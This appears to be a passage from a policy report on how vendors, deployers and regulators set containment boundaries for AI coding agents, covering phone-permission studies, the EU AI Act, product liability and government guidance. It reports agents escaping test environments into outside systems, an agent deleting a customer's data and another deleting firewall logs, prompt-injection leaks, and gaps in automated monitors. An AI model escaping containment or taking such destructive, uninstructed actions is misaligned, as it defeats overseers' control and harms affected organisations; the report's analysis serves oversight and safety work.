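Two years later, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how often a first answer matches what people want later. The study used data from 131 people who had carried modified phones for at least 20 days. About once a day, the phone showed participants a request that an app had just made, and they said whether they would have allowed it. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests.

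The researchers then worked out how often different policies would have matched these answers. They also divided participants into two groups. The 47% who refused between 10% and 90% of requests tended to consider whether the app was visible. The rest nearly always gave the same answer.

| Policy | Everyone | People who varied their answers | People who rarely did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything accepted at installation | 25% | 44% | 6% |
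| Ask once for each app and permission | 85% | 64% | 93% |
| Classifier after 12 answers from the user | 97% | about 80% | close to 100% |

(The figures are medians, so the first column isn't an average of the other two.)

The classifier starts as a model trained on other people's answers, then learns from the new user's first 12 answers. It bases its predictions on the type of data, whether the requesting app is visible, which app is on the screen, and how often this user has refused similar requests. If its confidence is low, the phone can prompt the user instead.

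The classifier was right 97% of the time overall, but it still got about one decision in five wrong for people who varied their answers, the group for whom a single rule works worst. When the model had only other users' data and the new user had not yet answered anything, it was right 67% of the time overall and only 56% of the time for this group, which is little better than guessing. A vendor with millions of customers would still have to ask each of them something.

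Refusing also had no consequences for the participants, because their answers did not block any data. On a real phone, a refusal might stop the app from working. This could partly explain the contrast with Claude Code users, who approve nearly every prompt, since an agent often can't continue until they do. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that nobody would try to fool the classifier, but an agent's automated reviewer has to work even when someone does.

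### When to ask

*How to Ask for Permission* treats the user's attention as a limited resource and gives designers a procedure for saving it. The designer goes through these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. **Can the user easily undo the action, or would abuse of it be merely annoying?** The system should allow it automatically and record which app did it.
2. **Does the user start the action, or can the user alter it?** The system should provide a trusted interface, which is a button, file picker or preview that the operating system draws and the app cannot fake. Chrome's window for choosing a file to upload is one example.
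3. **Can the action wait for an answer?** The system should show a prompt.

If all three answers are "no", the system has to ask for permission at installation. The researchers' example is a security app that erases the text messages on a stolen phone, when the owner no longer has the phone and can't approve the request.

The researchers sorted 83 smartphone permissions by how the system should grant each one. The system could grant 55% automatically and handle 23% through a trusted interface. Another 16% needed prompts, and 6% needed a warning at installation. In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of one prompt for every four apps. The scheme therefore needs few prompts, but the researchers did not test it on users, so the study does not show whether people would answer those prompts well.

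The same procedure can be applied to an agent that fixes a bug and then looks after the program:

| Agent's action | What decides it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a function in a version-controlled folder | The user can easily undo it | Allow it and keep a record |
| Email the client that the bug is fixed | The user asked for the email and can alter it | Show the exact message, with a send button that the model cannot press |
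| Delete a cloud storage volume that is in the way | It is permanent, nobody asked for it, and it can wait | Prompt the user |
| Cancel a leaked access key at 3 a.m. | It is disruptive and cannot wait | Get approval in advance, for that type of key only |

An action's place in the table can change. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so a deletion there is easier to undo, and an agent might not need to ask about it. If a file contains a password and the agent has network access, reading the file can lead to a disclosure the user can't undo, even though reading seems harmless by this procedure.

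The second question is the hardest to apply to agents. Someone who presses "send" on a phone clearly wants to send that message, but an agent's user starts a task and the agent chooses the steps. If every step counted as something the user had started, the deletion at PocketOS would have counted too. A safer reading would cover only steps that the user named or saw in their final form.

### Who may install an app

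A phone's maker can also decide which apps people may install. For years, Apple let ordinary iPhone users install apps only from its own store. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platform companies to let people install apps and app stores from other suppliers. The companies can still take measures to protect the device, but they must justify them and show that they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple now allows rival stores on iPhones in the EU, though it still checks the apps they distribute.

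Android has moved in the other direction. It always allowed sideloading (installing apps from outside the official store), and Mayrhofer and colleagues wrote that the platform did not require central vetting of developers. In August 2025, Google announced that it would start verifying developers' identities, even for those who never use its store.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the new checks took effect on 30 September 2026 at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google plans to start extending them to every country in January 2027, first through seven app distributors and then, over several months, to every source of apps on certified Android devices. In Europe, the checks will presumably have to meet the Digital Markets Act's test.

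People can still install an unregistered app through ADB, a developer tool run from a connected computer, or through what Google calls the advanced flow. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps in the advanced flow. The user turns on an option in the developer settings, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

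Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee, show government identification and list all their apps. It also argues that people bought Android phones on the promise that they could run any software they chose, and that Google is now "irrevocably" blocking this. The last claim goes too far, because the advanced flow exists. But the flow doesn't help a small developer much if everyone who wants the app has to wait a day. Students and hobbyists can avoid the fee and the identity check only if they share an app with no more than 50 devices.

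According to Google, registered apps account for over 99% of installs, so few people will notice the change. That figure doesn't measure how much the remaining apps matter to the people who use them, though. The rules also apply to phones running Android 7.0 or later, including many that people bought long before Google announced the rules. A vendor that can set a boundary can usually move it afterwards. Codex administrators can guard against this by listing the permission profiles they accept, but phone owners have no equivalent.

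The 24-hour wait is the most useful part of the scheme for agent vendors to study. Google says it wants to protect everyday users from scams while letting experienced users accept the risk. A scammer on the phone can talk a victim through a series of clicks, but a day's wait gives the victim time to ask someone else. A similar delay before the first use of `--yolo` on a laptop would stop people from removing the boundary out of impatience. The delay would be unworkable in disposable containers, because developers may create a new one for every task.

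Simons (2026), in *Take a look*, describes users' frustration with the wait and cites a poll that found widespread opposition. The Android news site he writes for ran the poll, and its readers are probably more interested in sideloading than most people. The scheme is too new for anyone to know how many scams it prevents.

### An agent cannot list its needs in advance

Developers declare an Android app's permissions before anyone installs it, and the app cannot request anything outside that list. An agent has no such list, because it can take an "arbitrary range of actions", as Michael and Roesner put it. In the bug fix, nobody knows whether the agent will need a database until it tries to reproduce the fault.

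Phone permissions are also narrower than an agent's. Access to the calendar covers only the calendar, while permission to run shell commands can cover files, programs and the network. Asking once and reusing the answer matched only 64% of decisions by the phone users who varied their answers. It would probably do worse for an agent, whose reasons for using a permission change with every task.

Several systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed adapt ideas from phones anyway. One predicts what users will allow from a limited set of their past decisions, much like the 2017 classifier. IsolateGPT and GAAP save each answer as a rule and apply it to later requests, as phones do after a first prompt. MiniScope comes closest to writing the missing list, because it calculates the smallest set of necessary privileges.

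Other parts of the phone model don't depend on a list. A vendor can turn on a sandbox for everyone, let users share a file by picking it, and end a permission when the task ends. A cloud host can cancel access tokens that nobody has used for months. Canceling unused tokens would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS if the company had stopped using the token involved.

An agent could also declare what access it needs for each task. For the bug fix, it might ask for the project folder, the package registry and permission to push to one branch. The user would approve these together before work began, and the sandbox would enforce them. If the agent later needed a test database, it would have to ask for it. Claude Code users do seem to read plans, so they might well read such a list.

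The agent would have to write the list before it read the bug report. Otherwise a prompt injection in the report could add an attacker's address to the list, and the user might approve it with everything else.

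## What the law requires of vendors and deployers

Browser and phone makers set most of their containment boundaries before any law required them to. Vendors and deployers of AI agents already face several laws, and more will apply over the next two years. These laws contain general rules on product safety, security and liability but hardly mention agents, so lawyers have to work out what they mean for a containment boundary.

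In a hypothetical case, a developer at an eight-person firm that looks after a bakery's website runs a coding agent on the server that holds the bakery's orders. The agent's sandbox keeps blocking an installation, so he turns it off with a flag that the vendor supplies but warns against. Later he asks the agent to free some disk space, and it deletes the bakery's order history, which nobody has backed up.

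| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever holds or handles personal data | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm | Since 1 January 2026 |
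| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", a phrase the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes from the Act.

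The agent's vendor is therefore the provider and the eight-person firm is the deployer. The developer who typed the flag is neither, because he works under the firm's authority. The freelancer on her client's server is a deployer. Someone who uses an agent at home to sort holiday photos has no deployer duties, because the Act exempts purely personal use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts most open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. The Act covers companies outside the EU, including American vendors, if people use their systems' output inside the EU (Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026)).

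### Which agents are high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. But the duties on human oversight and on deployers apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review).

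When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The bakery's coding agent is very probably in this group. Like every deployer, the firm must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. A short lesson on what the flag does would be a sensible way to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, the firm need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

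The Act classifies an agent by its purpose, but how much damage the agent can do depends on what it can reach. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even inside a sealed container, while one that fixes bugs usually is not, even with full control of a live database. This makes sense for a law concerned with unfair hiring and wrongful arrest, but it means the strictest rules don't cover most of the failures that a sandbox prevents.

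The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors update agents constantly, and it is unclear which update would end the exemption.

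### If the agent were high-risk

Suppose the bakery's agent also screened job applications, and the deletion happened in 2028. Article 14 of the Act would then require the vendor to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The vendor can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The vendor must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

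Article 14 requires supervision rather than containment, so an agent with clear logs and a good stop button might satisfy it without any sandbox. Articles 9 and 15 come closer to requiring one. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses in them. A sandbox is an obvious way to do both, but a vendor could argue for another method.

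The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. They must follow the vendor's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

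The duty to follow instructions matters most for the flag that turns off the sandbox. If the vendor's instructions say to keep the sandbox on, a deployer that turns it off breaks the law, even though the software allows it. If the instructions tell customers to choose according to their risk tolerance, as OpenAI's advice for Codex does, the deployer has probably not broken this particular rule.

Article 14 requires that oversight also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This limits what a vendor might gain by shipping a weakly contained product with strict instructions and leaving customers responsible for any breach of them. If customers routinely remove the sandbox, the vendor could hardly call the removal unforeseeable.

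### Can a flag turn a deployer into a provider?

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk (European Commission's *Article 25*). An eight-person firm would struggle to meet these duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system complies.

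Under the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, turning off a sandbox is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

The vendor supplied the flag and presumably accounted for it in its assessment, in which case the firm would remain a deployer. If the developer had instead removed the sandbox by editing the agent's source code, the vendor probably would not have planned for that change. The firm could then become the provider of the altered agent if the vendor had relied on the sandbox to comply.

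A vendor remains responsible as provider when a customer uses an override the vendor supplied, but may lose that role if the customer breaks a boundary that has no override. This gives vendors a reason to offer fewer overrides. The case is harder when a vendor supplies an override but leaves it out of its assessment. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

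The third way to become a provider may apply to more small firms. If the firm used an ordinary coding agent to rank job applicants, it would become a provider even if it never changed the sandbox. The original vendor would normally have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give the firm technical access. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so vendors have a strong incentive to specify this.

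Two authorities might investigate the same incident. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises a provider that makes both the agent and the model inside it, as OpenAI does with Codex. National authorities supervise agents built on another company's model and ordinary deployers such as the firm. The AI Office's fines go to the EU budget, so they would not compensate the bakery.

### The escapes and the research exemption

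The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable, and they may apply to vendors' own tests. Makers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyber offence (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Since 10 August 2026, an implementing regulation has set out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints outside experts and runs proceedings that can end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

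The first test of these rules concerns the agents that left OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and got into other organisations' systems. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to makers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had reportedly volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient.

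Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

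Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the escapes happened during testing. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemptions are meant to respect freedom of science and support innovation, according to the Act's recitals (Future of Life Institute).

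The exemption for testing covers only the period before release or use. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if no customer has it. On that reading, the exemption could apply differently to the models in Anthropic's six runs. The case for it is strongest for the unreleased research model and weaker for any model that was already on sale or in regular use by staff when it escaped.

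The Commission could also cite Article 55, which requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would add little to that requirement. Consistent with this reading, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 55 binds only the provider of a model on the EU market, and that an unreleased model has no provider in that sense.

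The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. Neither company planned for its agents to leave the test environment, so the fact that the agents reached real companies does not settle whether the exemption applies. No EU court has ruled on these questions.

If the Commission wins, the law will require vendors to contain models during their own tests, which customers do not control. This would give the bakery no more protection, because the dispute is not about the settings vendors offer customers.

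### A secure default

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, comes closest to requiring vendors to choose a particular boundary. It covers software sold in the EU, including the remote services a program needs to work, so a coding agent that people install on their computers should qualify. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration", where their cybersecurity risk assessment makes this applicable. Users must be able to reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on other terms only for a tailor-made product.

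The same annex requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces and reduce the impact of incidents, but it does not specify how. It is easy to argue that Codex, which starts with a sandbox, is secure by default. Anthropic would have to argue that an automated reviewer without a sandbox is also a secure default for Claude Code. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked some dangerous commands but missed others, so a regulator could disagree. Until standards or enforcement decisions address agents, nobody can be sure which defaults comply.

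The regulation does not forbid overrides, and it requires an easy way to opt out of automatic security updates, which are on by default where applicable. But manufacturers must base their risk assessment on reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. Claude Code users bypass every check often enough that Anthropic could not treat that mode as rare.

In the bakery's case, the vendor would have to show that it shipped a secure default and explained the risks of changing it. The bakery has no duty under this regulation to keep that default, because it only uses the product. The requirement applies from 11 December 2027, and it covers products already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later.

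The reporting duties, which also cover older products, took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It would have to report an attacker's use of a flaw in the sandbox, but not necessarily an agent's deletion of files after its user removed the sandbox.

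Under the AI Act amendments, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this.

### Compensation from the maker

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. The maker must compensate people for damage caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

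Under the earlier law, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its control. The new directive restricts this defence for software. A maker keeps control of a product while it can supply updates, and remains liable for defects that its updates cause or that a missing safety update leaves in place. If an agent was safe in January and a March update made it search for other people's passwords, the vendor could not escape liability by showing that the January version was safe.

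The flag is a different problem because the developer changed a setting in a program the vendor had not altered. The bakery's lawyer could argue that the product included the flag from the start and that its use was foreseeable. The vendor would answer that nobody is entitled to expect a sandbox's protection after turning it off. The vendor's warning helps but may not be enough, because under the directive's recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. No court has applied these rules to an agent's settings.

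The bakery would lose anyway, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. If the firm had been hosting a private customer's wedding photos, the customer could claim for their destruction, provided she suffered a financial loss and the agent was defective.

Suppose restoring her photos costs €3,000 and a court finds the vendor 40% responsible and the firm 60%. She can recover the full €3,000 from the vendor, because a third party's fault does not reduce what a maker owes the victim. The vendor can then try to recover €1,800 from the firm under national law. If the firm is bankrupt, the vendor bears the whole loss.

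If the injured person ran the agent at home, turned off its sandbox herself and lost her own photos, a court could reduce her compensation to €1,200, or to nothing, because of her own fault. Claude Code makes users accept responsibility in a dialogue before they first bypass its checks. In the EU, a vendor cannot use such a dialogue to exclude liability under the directive, but could use it as evidence that the user knew the risk.

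### What the firm owes the bakery

The bakery's main claim is against the firm, under their contract and national negligence law. The contract may cap what the bakery can recover. Because the order history contains names and addresses, the GDPR adds duties that neither party can avoid by blaming the agent.

Under the GDPR, the bakery is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the firm is the processor, which handles the data on the bakery's behalf. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, including measures to restore data after an incident. It does not mention agents, but running one without a sandbox on a server with no backup would be hard to defend. The firm must tell the bakery about the deletion without undue delay. The bakery then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's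 rights at risk.

Under the GDPR, organisations that hold personal data are already expected to set an adequate boundary, whatever the vendor's default. The vendor also has duties for data that the agent sends to the vendor's servers, but generally not for data that stays on the organisation's own servers. The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, but these were not yet law when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in the summer of 2026.

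### California and the excuse that the agent did it

Under California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the vendor, any separate company that made the model, and the firm that uses the agent.

The statute alone doesn't make any of them liable. The bakery must still prove its case, for example that the firm was negligent and that the negligence caused the loss. Defendants can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and other people's share of the fault. The vendor could therefore tell the jury that the firm ignored its warning and removed the sandbox. The firm could answer that the vendor made removal too easy, or that a well-designed agent would not delete orders to free disk space.

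AB 316 does not specify who should have set the boundary, so a court would decide after the damage, based on who took reasonable care. In California, defendants who share the blame for a financial loss are generally each liable for all of it, so the bakery might collect everything from a vendor that was only slightly at fault. However, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The bakery has a more secure claim under its contract with the firm.

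The line between the forbidden defence and a permitted one is also unsettled. The firm can no longer argue that the agent decided by itself to delete the orders, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen the deletion, and the same log may be evidence for both arguments. The foreseeability argument is weak for the firm, because the vendor had warned it about running the agent without a sandbox. It is stronger for a company that kept every limit on and whose agent found a way around them.

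The best-known American ruling on agents from 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, treated an agent's access to a website as its user's under the anti-hacking statute. A court deciding who must pay for lost data would apply different law, though a vendor might still cite the ruling to argue that the firm, as the user, is also responsible for the deletion.

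## What official guidance tells organisations that deploy agents

No law specifies which folders the bakery's web firm may let its agent access, or who should approve a deletion. Several governments have published more practical advice. It is not binding, but a court might well consult it when deciding whether the firm took reasonable care.

### How six agencies divide the work

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the most detailed advice on everyday use. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It is for organisations in government, critical infrastructure and industry. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

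The agencies divide their advice among developers, who build agents, vendors, who sell them, and operators, who run them and are roughly the same as deployers. They say developers should design points at which a person can watch, interrupt or approve the agent's work. Developers and vendors should build in fail-safe defaults, containment that limits how far damage can spread, a way to return to an earlier version, and logging that is on from the start.

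Vendors and operators share the remaining work. They should configure the agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, isolate it from other systems, and prevent it from writing to its own logs. They should also widen its access in stages and narrow it again if evaluations go badly.

The agencies give the vendor and the administrator the same duty without saying whose comes first, so it is unclear who has failed when nobody carries it out. For example, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start, which is the opposite of failing safe. Anthropic could blame the administrator for not changing that setting, and the administrator could blame Anthropic for shipping it.

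The guidance is clearer about human approval. Designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. In Michael and Roesner's tests, the Claude chatbot fell short of this by sometimes creating email drafts without the required approval.

Claude Code's automated reviewer is harder to judge against this guidance, because the agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. But they also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Codex's default is closer to this advice than Claude Code's auto mode, which lets some network requests through without a person's approval. To follow the advice, a deployer using auto mode would have to add rules that require a prompt.

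The agencies want constraints that an agent cannot override, and they say agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They do not discuss whether a person should be able to remove the constraints. A vendor could plausibly follow all their advice and still ship a flag like `--yolo`, but a company that used the flag outside a container would be granting the broad access the agencies warn against.

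One scenario in the guidance shows why it matters who instructs an agent. A company gives an agent write access to its whole file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agent had permission to delete the logs even though the employee did not. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with more authority than the person directing it.

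### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open the same document by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Their conclusion is slightly less strict, recommending that organisations *begin* with low-risk tasks.

Many companies have already gone further. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent works on live cloud systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes examples from companies that deploy agents. Bank of Singapore uses an agent to read clients' tax submissions and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The drug company MSD uses agents to help produce protocols for clinical trials. People review the work in both cases, but most people would consider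 the data sensitive.

Dayos, a Singaporean software company, comes closer to the agencies' advice. Before replacing its system for internal IT requests with an agent, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer |
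| 30% | Corrections to accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

Read strictly, the agencies' advice would allow the agent only the first group of actions. Dayos treats all of these as reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. That works for honest mistakes, but even these actions can do lasting harm. If an attacker talked the agent into resetting someone else's password, the attacker could copy that person's files long before the audit, and changing the password back would not retrieve them.

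"Low-risk" has the same weakness as the AI Act's categories, because it describes the task, not what the agent can reach. A manager who approved agents only for test environments would have approved the one at PocketOS. This may be why the agencies list safeguards for deleting critical records even though they advise against giving agents critical work.

### American practices for agents that break out

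CISA and the NSA, which also co-wrote the May guidance, joined NIST in October to publish NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "AI". Johnson describes "SI" as the American government's preferred term. The document defines an SI agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools, a definition that includes ordinary coding agents.

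*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It says the advice applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, and that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

NIST and its partners define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has imposed. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

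The deletion at PocketOS would probably count as a control incident. The leak of files from Cowork would instead be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because an attacker's hidden instructions caused it, and actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed under the definition.

Anthropic's escaped models are harder to classify because they were told to attack something. But the task covered only made-up targets, and the agencies specifically include cases where an agent exploits a misconfiguration that people introduced. The definition of a near-miss could cover far more of Anthropic's tests, because any run with an unintended internet connection arguably created a foreseeable risk of escape.

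A weakness of this definition is that it measures the agent against the operator's own limits, so an operator who sets few limits has few incidents to report. The bakery's web firm could claim that its agent broke no rule, because the developer never told it to leave the orders alone. Most people would reply that "don't delete the customer's orders" was an implicit rule. The definition probably covers this case because it includes the word "implicit", but less obvious cases will be open to dispute.

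The containment practices issued after the summer's escapes are stricter than those from May. Operators should use disposable machines where possible, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and restrict it to a strict list of addresses if they can. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", whereas the May advice was to assume that agents might behave unexpectedly.

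Johnson reports that the October document warns against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this, because the tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want executives, once they know the risks, to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

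The May guidance has no advice on warning outsiders whom an agent has harmed. The October practices recommend that organisations set up a channel in advance for affected third parties to report incidents. They also recommend that, after an incident, organisations coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

All of this is voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on it. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". A reporting channel is of little use to victims who haven't noticed anything wrong, like the two that Anthropic contacted after its tests. The operator has to contact them first, which it can do only if its logs show where the agent went.

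### Singapore gives the outer limit to the deployer

Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). By June, IMDA had revised it using feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA holds that the deploying organisation and the people who oversee its agents remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that, within the organisation, senior managers decide what the agents are for and which data they can use, product teams design and test them, and security teams set the baseline protections. Users would attend training, follow the policies and report problems.

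Two of its recommendations cover how much a user may decide. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Because users differ in their appetite for risk, an organisation may also let them add boundaries to the ones it has defined, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. In that example, the user can only tighten the organisation's boundary.

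The first rule would have stopped the employee who wanted the firewall logs deleted, but it would offer much less protection where the user already has broad access. A developer with full rights over a hosting account could give an agent all those rights without breaking the rule, which is why IMDA also tells organisations to give agents only the minimum access a task needs.

IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. It advises organisations to make a tool impossible for an agent to call, rather than telling the agent not to use it. Where only a weaker limit is available, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

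IMDA takes approval fatigue more seriously than the six agencies do. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent when there are many. It wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk. Reviewers might edit the agent's plan for a complex task, and organisations can require a written justification for a high-risk action. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond, which would at least show a manager if someone had approved 200 requests in a row at two seconds each.

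A deployer doesn't have to accept the vendor's default. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, restricts the agents built into its suppliers' products to those products unless it decides otherwise. It reasons that suppliers have tested their agents in their own systems but not necessarily across several companies' systems. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for narrow access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent a smaller job. An eight-person firm can switch products but is unlikely to get a vendor to add a feature.

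### China starts from standards

Three Chinese authorities, including the internet regulator and the economic planning agency, issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The newsletter Sinocism has published an English translation of the guidelines, the *Implementation Opinions*.

The document's basic principles treat safety, reliability and trustworthiness as "bottom-line requirements" at every stage from research to use. They call for a governance system that combines existing regulations, industry self-discipline and clear red lines. They do not specify who should set an agent's boundary.

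More concretely, the authorities want developers to have better tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour by agents. They plan standards for security, certification and the connections between agents and other software, and they support making standards mandatory in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. If a mandatory standard covered containment, it would set a limit that vendors, deployers and users could not change.

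The University of Hong Kong's note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts this top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. It counts 19 priority uses, in areas including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking. An organisation that followed the six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks could hardly pursue most of these uses.

| Guidance | Who sets the default | Who may widen it | What to log | Who is accountable |
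|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Developers and vendors build it in; vendors and operators configure it | Vendors and operators, in stages; never the agent | Prompts, tool use, reasoning, decisions, actions and changes of privilege | Whoever the organisation's policies name |
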